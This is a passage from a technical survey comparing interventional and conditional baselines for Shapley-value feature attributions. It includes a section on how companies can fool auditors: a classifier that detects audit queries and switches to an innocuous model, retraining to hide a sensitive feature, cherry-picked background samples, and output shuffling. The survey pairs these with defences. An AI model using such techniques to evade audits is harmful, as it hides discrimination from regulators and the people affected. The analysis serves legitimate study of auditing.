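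Defenders of interventional baselines reply that the two networks compute different functions, and that an explanation of mechanism should show the difference. The penalty trained the network not to use the entry for sex, and the interventional value reflects this. The moving company's auditor would need an analysis that can detect this change, but the conditional values hardly change.

The last column of the insurer's table shows why the reply matters in practice. The four formulas agree only as long as everyone learns to drive at 18. If the insurer starts to accept people who learned late, a 50-year-old with 2 years' experience will pay between 570 and 1,770 euros, depending on which formula the insurer has been using. Unlike the conditional credits, the interventional credits distinguish the formulas before such a customer arrives. Frye and colleagues would object that a neural network's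 outputs on unfamiliar inputs are too erratic for a controlled study of its formula. This is a serious objection to reading much into the size of an interventional credit, but a weaker objection to relying on the zero in the Census experiment, where the training penalty had acted on exactly those outputs.

### When the model drops out of its own explanation

Suppose a model is as good as the data allow, so that its predicted probability of each outcome $y$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. The conditional value function then becomes

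$$v(S) = E\big[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the model $f$, only the probability of the outcome given the kept features, which is a fact about the population. Frye and colleagues call this the optimal-model limit. In this limit, a feature receives credit according to how well it predicts the outcome.

Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, with 82.2% accuracy. Because so few combinations of answers were possible, they could draw the conditional replacements directly from respondents who had given the same answers to the kept questions. They then trained a new forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the ten features and calculated each feature's Shapley value from the accuracy it added. These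 values agreed with the original forest's average conditional values but not with its interventional values.

The result supports using the conditional baseline to measure which features carry information about the outcome. It also shows a limit of that measure, because the retrained forests yielded the same values as the original. Someone with the survey data could therefore have produced almost the same account of the original forest without ever seeing it. The forests' values agree on average over the dataset, and explanations of single predictions may still differ between forests. But as a model improves, its conditional values depend less on anything specific to it.

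Whether this is a merit depends on what the reader wants to learn. Chen and colleagues consider it one in biology, where a researcher looking for genes that affect a drug's success does not care which of several correlated genes a particular model happened to select. Miroshnikov and colleagues also suggest the conditional baseline for scientific work, but favour the interventional one for explaining the model itself. The same property is a fault when the claim is about mechanism. Two systems that reach excellent predictions by different computations would get the same conditional values, so those values could not support a claim about how either system works.

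### A second model inside the explanation

The interventional baseline needs only a list of past cases to draw from, while the conditional baseline needs the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of kept ones. Past cases that exactly match the kept features are usually too rare to supply this distribution, so the analyst must estimate it, usually with another trained model. Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing replacements from a conditional distribution or retraining the model without the feature, and these remedies also usually require training another model. The title of a later version of their paper, written with Zhou, states that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

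Frye and colleagues offer two estimators. The first is a generative model that learns to fill in missing features realistically. The second is a *surrogate*, a separate network that receives only the kept features and learns to predict the output of the model under study. On the drug data, the squared error in predicting that output was 0.0634 for the interventional baseline, 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0441 for the surrogate, close to the best possible error of 0.0436. On the Census data, the errors were 0.0344, 0.0300 and 0.0250, but they could not calculate the best possible error. The conditional values in their Census experiment came from the generative model, which achieved less than half of the surrogate's improvement over the interventional baseline. Those values are therefore rough estimates, although there is good theoretical reason to expect conditional values to be similar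 for two networks that nearly always agree.

Later work has mostly improved the second model. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package, first developed for Aas and colleagues' methods, that now offers many regression techniques for building that model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained for tabular data. Errors in the second model affect the credits, and a reader cannot distinguish them from the behaviour of the first model. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that nobody had derived rigorous error bounds for the approximations then in use.

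*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) has since provided confidence intervals for a measure of each feature's overall importance. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In simulations with 500 cases and independent features, Gnasso's intervals contained it 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those features fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix the problem. The estimates are therefore least certain for strongly correlated features, where the choice of baseline matters most.

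For such features, Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for the whole correlated group. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the interventional and conditional baselines give identical credits if the groups are independent of one another and each group counts as one player in the Shapley calculation. In the insurer's case, age and experience together would account for all 300 euros under either baseline. But grouping them would leave the customer, and any auditor, unable to tell which of the two the insurer charges for.

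## Positions between the two: choosing by purpose, or restricting interventions to realistic inputs

Chen and colleagues, two of whom created SHAP, argue that the right baseline depends on the analyst's purpose. They recommend the interventional baseline, which is "true to the model", for learning how a particular model works, and the conditional baseline, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world the data describes. Other researchers have kept looking for a single definition, and propose hybrids that intervene on the inputs but ignore or discount the unrealistic combinations that result.

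### Three tests on linear models

Chen and colleagues tested their view on linear models, where they could calculate conditional credits by assuming the features were jointly normal. Correlation between features makes their conditional credits more similar. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature has mean zero, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). The interventional credits are 1, 2 and 3, but if $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, their conditional credits are both about 2.5.

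Chen and colleagues used health survey records of 25,535 Americans to train a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The interventional baseline gave BMI zero credit. The conditional baseline gave BMI some credit, because it correlates with inputs the model uses, and gave the other four features less credit than the interventional baseline did.

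For a case where the model itself matters, they used data on applicants to LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they set the top features to their averages one at a time, up to ten, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

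This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets that feature to its mean. The test confirms that interventional credits predict the effect of editing one entry on the form, but it does not show that a real applicant could change that entry alone, or at all, since one of the features is age.

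The third test used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional credit, at every position in the list. When the lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, the right one still gets some conditional credit but no interventional credit.

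Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Interventional credits for the elastic net did about as well as conditional credits for the lasso, and took seconds to compute instead of six hours. Sharing credit among correlated genes improved the results, whether the sharing came from the model or the baseline. The simulation also favoured the conditional baseline, because no gene was an effect of the drug response. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, conditional credits are misleading because one feature, glucose, is an effect of the outcome.

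### A case against Shapley values altogether

A few months earlier, Kumar and colleagues had instead concluded from the same problems that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. They call the choice of baseline a catch-22 because conditional credits depend on which features the analyst lists, while interventional credits depend on the model's outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

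Several of Kumar and colleagues' objections hold even when the features are independent and the two baselines agree. For example, if a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each have an average of zero, removing any of them brings the expected output to zero. Every feature therefore gets credit of $f(x)/d$, even if one has a value of 1,000 and another 0.001. They also question the comparison with the average, because there may be no case with the average outcome. The invented insurer's young customer learns why the premium is 300 euros above the average of 870, which no customer pays.

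The credits also don't show what people should change. Suppose a score is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the average score is zero. A person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and $x$ gets a credit of 2. The person might reasonably take this as a reason to raise $x$ further, which would lower the score. This weakens the case for using the LendingClub rankings as advice to applicants, as Chen and colleagues do.

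Kumar and colleagues cite research in which data scientists trusted SHAP's output without accurately understanding what it represented. Asking readers which version they prefer may not help. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, which produces even more unrealistic inputs than the usual interventional baseline.

Chen and colleagues reply that each baseline is meaningful in its proper context. The two positions overlap, since Kumar and colleagues also want methods designed for specific uses. Abandoning Shapley values would remove the difficulty in the product example, which depends on how the Shapley value divides credit. The catch-22 would remain, because any method that removes features needs a baseline.

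### Intervening, then discarding the impossible

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier made the case for the interventional baseline with Janzing, and they still object that conditional credits change with the data when the model does not. They take the model from Janzing and colleagues' example, which returns the first of its two inputs, but let $x_2$ match $x_1$ only with probability $p$. When $x_2 = 1$, its conditional credit is

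$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The conditional credit rises from 0 when the inputs are unrelated to 1/4 when they always match, even though the model does not change. The interventional credit is 0 throughout.

The objection needs a qualification, because interventional credits also depend on the data. The insurer's credit for age, −5 × (20 − 35), includes the customers' average age, but it does not depend on the correlation between the kept and removed features. Also, someone who wants credits to be true to the data would see the change in $\phi_2$ as the method working properly.

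ManifoldShap draws replacements as the interventional baseline does, throws away every combination that falls outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs, and averages the model's output over the rest:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z]$$

Restricting interventions to realistic inputs differs from using the conditional baseline because the restriction depends on whether a combination is realistic, not on how common it is among cases with the kept values. Suppose the insurer's customers now include some people who learned to drive late. Half of all customers are 20 with 2 years of experience, 40% are 50 with 32 years, and 10% are 50 with 2 years. The premium formula is unchanged.

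| What the analyst keeps | Interventional v(S) | ManifoldShap v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 990 | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Age 50 | 840 | 840 | 660 |

At age 20, ManifoldShap discards the impossible driver with 32 years of experience and gives the same result as the conditional baseline. Both levels of experience occur at age 50, so there it discards nothing and matches the interventional baseline.

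If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the outputs differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues prove that neither the interventional nor the conditional baseline has this guarantee if $Z$ leaves out even a small share of real cases. The conditional baseline fails because a rare case with an extreme output can shift its averages. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other way of drawing replacements with this guarantee stays closer to the interventional distribution than ManifoldShap's.

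Restricting interventions to realistic inputs loses the dummy property, which guarantees that an unused input gets zero credit. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where the two inputs always match, an analyst who keeps $x_2 = 1$ must discard every draw with $x_1 = 0$. The unused input then gets a credit of 1/4, exactly as it does under the conditional baseline. Taufiq and colleagues can guarantee zero credit only if $Z$, the set of realistic inputs, is shaped like a box, so that each feature has the same realistic range whatever the values of the others, which is seldom true of correlated features. They reply, much as Frye and colleagues would, that zero credit could also mislead, because a function that does use the feature can agree with the model everywhere in $Z$.

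In simulations the loss was usually small. With two features correlated at 0.85 and a model that returned only the first, ManifoldShap gave the unused feature the larger credit for 4% of 500 points, compared with more than 30% for the conditional baseline and none for the interventional one. Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model so that the second feature mattered only in the region holding the least likely 0.1% of the data. The interventional baseline ranked that feature first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. Taufiq and colleagues scored both experiments against the interventional credits of the unaltered model. A defender of the interventional baseline could answer that the altered model does use the second feature, so the credits should have changed.

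The compromise fails when the realistic region is thin. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional baseline. With the insurer's original customers, who all started driving at 18, the two are identical. ManifoldShap therefore helps most when correlation is moderate, and least in the highly correlated cases that the two sides originally disagreed about.

### Weighting by how likely an input is

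Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the unrealistic combinations but make them count for little. They fill in the missing features from a fixed reference case $x'$ and multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the resulting input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{rest})\; p(x_S, x'_{rest})$$

They prove that this is the only value function that meets a list of requirements on both the model and the data. One requirement is that changing the model where data are scarce should have little effect on $v$. In a test on Census income data, they changed how a network used sex for inputs away from the data, while preserving over 99% of its predictions. The importance of sex fell sharply under the interventional baseline and by more than half under two estimates of the conditional one, but only slightly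 under their value function.

They give up explaining $f$ itself. Their credits add up to the change in $f \times p$ between the reference case and the case being explained, and a feature is guaranteed zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. An impossible driver has a density of zero, so the insurer's analyst would enter a premium of zero euros for that driver, whereas ManifoldShap would leave the driver out.

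Taufiq and colleagues show that multiplying the model by the density can fail badly, using two independent standard normal features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The product therefore depends only on $x_2$, which gets all the credit although the model does not use it. The example is contrived, but Yeh and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in photographs. Deleting the pixels that their method ranked highest reduced $f \times p$ faster than deleting those chosen by an ordinary reference baseline, but it reduced the model's output alone more slowly.

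### Finding the realistic region

Both hybrids need a model of the data distribution, which the ordinary interventional baseline does not. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real inputs from artificial mixtures and convert its outputs into a density. Taufiq and colleagues use a similar classifier in some experiments and a generative model in others. Either is easier to build than a model of the conditional distribution for every set of kept features. On one image dataset, Yeh and colleagues trained their classifier in 74 seconds, while the surrogate network for the conditional baseline took 2,976 seconds.

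ManifoldShap only requires classifying each input as realistic or not, so a poor density estimate affects it less than it affects the density-weighted method. In a simulation with 50 features, ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for about 80% of points with either a crude density estimate or the true density. The density-weighted method did so for less than 20% of points in both cases.

Even a yes-or-no judgment of whether an input is realistic is hard to obtain when there are many features. Taufiq and colleagues note that the squared error of kernel density estimation, a standard method that makes few assumptions, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $d$ the number of features. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many cases with one feature, but 67 million times as many with 100. The analyst must also choose where the region of realistic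 inputs ends, which the data do not determine. A wide region lets unreliable outputs back in, but a narrow one distorts the credits. When Taufiq and colleagues kept only the densest 80% of one simulated dataset, the credits for an unused feature no longer clustered around zero.

Causal knowledge can replace a density estimate. In *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) studied French motor insurance records, in which young drivers rarely have the best no-claims scores. Rozenfeld compared each driver only with others of the same age, and credited age with the difference between that age group's average prediction and the overall average. This assumes that age affects the score and not the reverse, and it gives up the rule that features with equal contributions get equal credit. For the invented insurer's original customers, this method would credit age with all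 300 euros and experience with none, although the insurer's formula includes a charge for each.

### What the purpose leaves open

Researchers do not all agree that the baseline should be chosen by purpose. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the conditional baseline as causally unsound, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats it as the standard and sets the interventional one aside. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is closer to Chen and colleagues' position, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a study should report the ones it makes.

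Stating the purpose does not always determine which baseline to use. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional baseline whenever the goal is to explain the model, which they consider the usual goal. But Frye and colleagues also claim to explain the model. They disagree with Janzing and colleagues about whether "the model" means a function on every possible input or its behaviour on inputs that occur. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if all the data lie on a diagonal, interventional credits reveal nothing about how certain simple step functions behave there, because changing the functions off the diagonal can produce any credits.

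One person may also need both answers. A refused applicant who wants to know which entry on the form counted against them needs the interventional baseline, as Chen and colleagues say. The same applicant may want to know whether the lender's decisions track race through some other entry, and interventional credits can fail to show this.

Chen and colleagues hope to avoid choosing between the two baselines by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the baselines agree. The insurer's original customers differ in only one such factor, the number of years since they turned 18, so rewriting the model this way would hide the same information that grouping age with experience hides.

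## How attributions can be manipulated under each baseline

Auditors often use attributions as evidence, and the company they are auditing usually controls the model, the data or both. Frye and colleagues' fine-tuned Census network could have misled an auditor, and other researchers have designed attacks specifically to mislead auditors, some of which do not change the model.

### A classifier that recognises an audit

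Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier. A regulator can query the classifier but cannot look inside it, and relies on SHAP or LIME to explain it. LIME runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a case, fits a simple linear model to the results and gives the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

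The company deploys a program that contains a biased classifier $f$, an innocuous classifier $\psi$ and a detector that chooses between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To build the detector, the company alters its own records the way the explanation method would, then trains a random forest to tell the altered records from the originals. It imitates LIME by adding random noise to every value, and SHAP by replacing a random subset of each record's features with values from a background set of ten typical cases. Because SHAP breaks the links between features, many of its queries don't look like real records, and the detector sends them to $\psi$.

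Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race for the defendants, the white share of the population for the communities and gender for the loan applicants. The innocuous classifiers used one or two invented features unrelated to the sensitive one, except for the loan applicants, where the classifier used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the program built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier.

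| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Same decision as biased classifier (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

With one harmless feature, LIME ranked the sensitive feature second or third only about as often as any other feature. SHAP was harder to fool. With two harmless features, it still ranked race first for a third of the COMPAS defendants, although Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature for any test case. They attribute the SHAP result to the rule that its credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one explains the prediction. The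 company also had to give up some of its discrimination to attack SHAP, since up to a quarter of the program's decisions differed from the biased classifier's.

The company does not need to know the auditor's exact settings. A program built for a background of ten typical cases worked equally well when the auditor used five or fifteen, and even better when the auditor replaced removed features with zeros.

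Defenders of the interventional baseline could argue that the Census network had stopped using the entry for sex. That defence fails for the two-part program, in which race decides the outcome for every defendant the detector accepts as real. The program treats two such defendants differently if they differ only in race, so a low credit for race is wrong about the function itself as well as its behaviour on real people. The attack does not violate the dummy property, which applies only to features the function doesn't use.

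### Training a model to hide a feature

The two-part program leaves a detector in the code for an inspector to find. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, avoid this by retraining an ordinary neural network with an extra penalty:

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

$L$ is the usual training loss, $n$ the number of training records, $x_{ij}$ the value of the sensitive feature $j$ in record $i$, and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the network respond less to small changes in the sensitive feature around each record.

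Before retraining, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people in census income records. After retraining, it did so for almost none. LIME's count fell from about 4,000 to 29, and four gradient-based explanation methods gave similar results. Across four datasets and ten sensitive features, accuracy on new cases fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and 7% to 19% of predictions changed. The attack changed a much larger share of predictions than Frye and colleagues' fine-tuning, which changed 1.5%.

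Dimanov and colleagues infer that the retrained networks still used the sensitive feature, because they were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant. This is possible because a network's output can be flat around each of two values of the feature and still differ between them. However, their version of SHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients, which are closely related to what the training penalised, so the result is weaker evidence about Shapley values that an auditor computes by swapping in other people's feature values.

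### Choosing the comparison cases

An interventional credit also depends on the *background*, the set of cases that supplies the replacements. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company can exploit this without changing its model.

In their scenario, an auditor has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's dataset and sees that one group does worse than another. The company says that legitimate features explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses Shapley values to divide the gap among the features, comparing members of the disadvantaged group with a background from the other group. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of full records from each group, and it chooses the sample.

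The invented car insurer can change the attributions by choosing the background sample. Its premium is 1,300 euros, minus 5 for each year of age and 15 for each year of driving experience, so a 50-year-old with 2 years of experience and a 29-year-old with 9 years both pay 1,020. The 20-year-old with 2 years of experience pays 150 more. If the background consists of the 50-year-olds, age gets all 150 euros of credit. If it consists of the 29-year-olds, age gets 45 and experience gets 105. An auditor who checks only whether the sample's premiums look typical cannot tell that the insurer selected the sample.

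Laberge and colleagues give each possible background record $z_j$ a weight $\omega_j$ and minimise

$$\Big|\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j)\Big| + \lambda\, W$$

where $\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's credit when $z_j$ alone is the background, and $W$ is the distance between the weighted and the original distributions of model outputs. The number $\lambda$ sets how much importance the company gives to avoiding detection. The company then draws its sample according to the weights.

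The auditor uses two statistical tests to compare the outputs in the sample with those in the full dataset. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for differences anywhere in the distribution, and the Wald test compares averages. On samples that had not been manipulated, the tests raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time, as designed. The company runs the same tests in advance and keeps only weights that the tests rarely flag.

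In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the sensitive feature's credit typically shrank by about 90% on two datasets and by about 50% on the other two. The best attacks on those other two also reached 90%. The auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud. Because the tests use only outputs, they miss a sample with the usual outputs but an unusual mix of features. The auditor could prevent this attack by choosing at random which records the company must hand over, without requiring it to disclose more of them.

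Companies can also manipulate the data used in simpler fairness checks. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies ways to make an audit dataset appear fair by a common measure of disparity between groups, and statistical tests for detecting this manipulation.

### Robustness to changes in the model and in the input

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far credits can move when someone changes the model or the input. Write $\phi(f,x)$ for the list of credits that model $f$ gives for input $x$, and $d$ for the number of features. If someone replaces $f$ with another model $f'$, the Shapley values satisfy

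$$\lVert \phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\cdot \begin{cases}\lVert f-f'\rVert_\infty & \text{interventional}\\ \lVert f-f'\rVert_{\infty,\mathcal X} & \text{conditional}\end{cases}$$

The first distance is the largest difference between the two models' outputs over all inputs. The second is the largest difference over only the inputs in $\mathcal X$, the set that can occur in the data.

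Suppose $f$ is the biased classifier and $f'$ is the two-part program with a perfect detector. They agree on every real input, so the conditional distance is zero and the conditional credits are identical. On unreal inputs their outputs can differ by 1. With ten features, this makes the interventional limit $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3. Any two lists of ten credits between −1 and 1 are at most that far apart, so the limit does not further restrict how much the interventional credits can differ.

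A more general result covers baselines that sometimes leave the data. If the outputs of both models lie between $-B$ and $B$, and a share $Q$ of the draws falls in a region where the models differ by at most $\delta$, then

$$|v_f(S)-v_{f'}(S)| \le \delta Q + 2B(1-Q)$$

If two classifiers with $B = 1$ agree on all real inputs, the difference is at most 0.2 under a baseline with 90% realistic draws. The limit rises as realistic draws become rarer.

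The comparison changes when the model stays the same and the input moves from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\lVert \phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\cdot\lVert x-x'\rVert_2\cdot\begin{cases}L & \text{interventional}\\ L+2BM & \text{conditional}\end{cases}$$

$L$ is the greatest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. The term $2BM$ comes from an extra assumption about the data, that for every set of kept features

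$$d_{TV}\big(p(X_{rest}\mid x_S),\,p(X_{rest}\mid x'_S)\big)\le M\,\lVert x_S-x'_S\rVert_2$$

The distance $d_{TV}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The assumption means that a small change in the kept values cannot greatly change which replacements are plausible. Lin and colleagues note that it fails for some data and holds for others only with a large $M$. For jointly normal features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they show that it holds with

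$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the features are independent and on the same scale, $M$ is zero. For two such features with a correlation of 0.9, $M$ is about 1.5, and at 0.99 it is about 5. For a classifier with $B = 1$, this adds about 3 and 10 to the constant.

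Each baseline has the better guarantee against only one of the two kinds of change. The interventional baseline uses the same replacements for every applicant, so similar applicants get similar credits, but it queries the model on some inputs where nobody has checked its behavior. The conditional baseline avoids those queries by choosing replacements to fit each applicant. Two nearly identical applicants may then get replacements from very different groups, and so different credits, even if the model treats the applicants alike.

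These are upper limits, so a higher limit does not prove that credits will actually move further, and Lin and colleagues call the limits overly conservative in many cases. But in an experiment with logistic regressions that nearly agreed on the data, the conditional credits were more robust to the change of model.

### Weak points of the conditional baseline

The conditional guarantee depends on the largest difference between two models' outputs on any input that can occur, however rare. A company can therefore change the conditional attributions by changing its model's outputs for a few unusual but possible applicants. Yeh and colleagues found this kind of weakness in two conditional estimates in their Census test.

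Lin and colleagues also assume that the analyst can calculate the conditional average exactly, without a second model. Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate network trained to the lowest possible error on a finite dataset averages the outputs for records that match the kept values exactly. They also find that the error can remain low when someone alters the training objective. Whoever trains the surrogate could therefore distort the credits and still cite a low error as evidence of quality. An auditor can train a separate surrogate, but needs enough real records.

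A company could also reduce a feature's conditional attribution by adding copies of the feature that the model doesn't use, because the copies receive a share of the attribution. Exact copies would look suspicious, but a lender might list closely related columns, such as district, postcode and nearest branch, without raising questions. Adding unused columns does not affect interventional attributions.

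The newer attacks (2024 to 2026) mostly target data and outputs, and none appears to target conditional attributions or the second model they rely on. This may only be because the interventional baseline is more common, since most of the SHAP package uses it. Laberge and colleagues leave a conditional version of their attack to future work. A successful one could be persuasive, because *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found that conditional Shapley values made analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

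### Changing the columns or the outputs

Some manipulation looks like routine data preparation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) shows that common choices, such as grouping ages into bands or encoding race in a particular way, can change the importance SHAP assigns to features. A company could use such choices to obscure discrimination, and an auditor would find it hard to prove intent.

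Other attacks change the model's scores after it has produced them. In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) consider a broker who sells access to someone else's model and has never seen its training data. Suppose the model scores two women at 0.9 and 0.6 and two men at 0.7 and 0.2. The broker's software reassigns the two highest scores to the men and the other two to the women. The average is still 0.6. A value function is an average of outputs, so in theory reassigning the scores does not change it.

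Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values give gender zero credit here, but the two SHAP package implementations they tested detected the shuffling to varying degrees. They add that an attacker could construct such a shuffle for other value functions, which would include the conditional baseline, though they did not test one. They suggest consistency checks as a defence. For example, an auditor could submit the same applicant alone and in a group, since the software cannot shuffle a single score.

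*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) replaces the single reshuffle with many small random swaps between people who are close in the ranking. The attacker needs only the scores and each person's protected feature. For a model of diabetes risk, the swaps reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 0.47 to −0.01, and SHAP then attributed almost nothing to gender. The attack was less reliable on German Credit, where the gap widened in five of the six settings.

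The attacker Khan and Khan describe may alter the scores in the layer that logs or reports them. If the company makes its decisions from the original scores and shows the auditor the altered ones, no baseline can reveal the bias.

### Defences and their limits

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed a defence against the two-part program. The auditor collects real records and compares the program's answer on each query with its answers on the most similar real records. If $d_{same}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer and $d_{other}$ the distance to neighbours with a different one, the query's score is

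$$\frac{d_{other}}{d_{same}+d_{other}}$$

A low score means that the program's answer differs from its answers on similar real cases. The auditor scores both ordinary records and the altered ones that SHAP or LIME creates. A large gap between the two sets of scores suggests that the program responds differently to audit queries. The auditor can then discard the suspicious queries and draw new ones until enough remain.

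On the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used, the method detected every attack with no false alarms, as long as the auditor set the alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The range for LIME is very narrow, and an auditor would have to choose the threshold without knowing which programs are honest. The honest programs in the test also followed very simple rules, and an honest neural network that behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs might set off the alarm.

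Discarding suspicious queries made race prominent again in the COMPAS explanations. It also changes the baseline to something like Taufiq and colleagues' ManifoldShap, so a feature the model doesn't use may get some credit.

Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic records can be expensive or hard to collect and that each query may cost money. A burst of queries could also alert the company. They did not test a program that cheats only occasionally, which would be harder to catch. Their method cannot detect a cherry-picked background, because the model behaves normally in that attack.

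Auditors could instead check the quality of the finished explanation, but some quality measures have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) compares two measures, AXE and PGI, in a replication of Slack and colleagues' attack. AXE always rated the correct explanation highest, but PGI sometimes rated a false one higher. PGI alters the features that an explanation ranks as important, so the program's detector may divert PGI's queries as well.

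The access that an attacker needs varies from full control of the model to a say in which columns the auditor sees.

| What the attacker manipulates | Exposed baseline | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs on unrealistic inputs | Interventional | The deployed program and a sample of real records |
| The model's response to small changes in a feature | Interventional, in gradient-based approximations | Training of the model |
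| The background sample | Interventional; conditional untested | Choice of the records the auditor receives |
| The model's outputs for rare real cases | Both | The deployed program |
| The surrogate or other second model | Conditional | Training of the second model |
| Unused columns that copy a sensitive feature | Conditional | Choice of the columns to list |
| The scores after the model has run | Both in theory; tested only on the SHAP package | The scores and each person's protected feature |

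## Which arguments carry over from input features to internal components

The arguments for each baseline depend on premises about input features. Janzing and colleagues assume that a program's inputs do not cause one another, and that its output on an impossible combination of inputs is still evidence about how it works. Frye and colleagues assume that the data distribution does not depend on the model. Attention heads and MLPs only partly satisfy these premises.

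### Two heads that always agree

Consider an invented network with two attention heads whose outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are single numbers. On every prompt, both equal $s$, which is +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half. The later layers compute

$$y = h_1 + 4\cdot[\,h_1=+1 \text{ and } h_2=-1\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The heads never disagree on a natural prompt, so $y$ always equals $s$. The extra term is a *dormant pathway*, a route through the network that is inactive on the inputs studied but that an intervention can switch on. Without it, the network would be Janzing and colleagues' model that returns the first of two equal inputs.

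On a prompt with $s=+1$, the output is 1, and the average over all prompts is 0.

| What the researcher keeps | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 0 | 0 |
| $h_1 = +1$ | 3 | 1 |
| $h_2 = +1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads | 1 | 1 |

The 3 arises because the interventional baseline draws $h_2$ from all prompts. Half of the draws give an output of 1, and the other half switch on the dormant pathway and give 5. The interventional Shapley values are

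$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(3-0)+(1-0)]=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-3)]=-1$$

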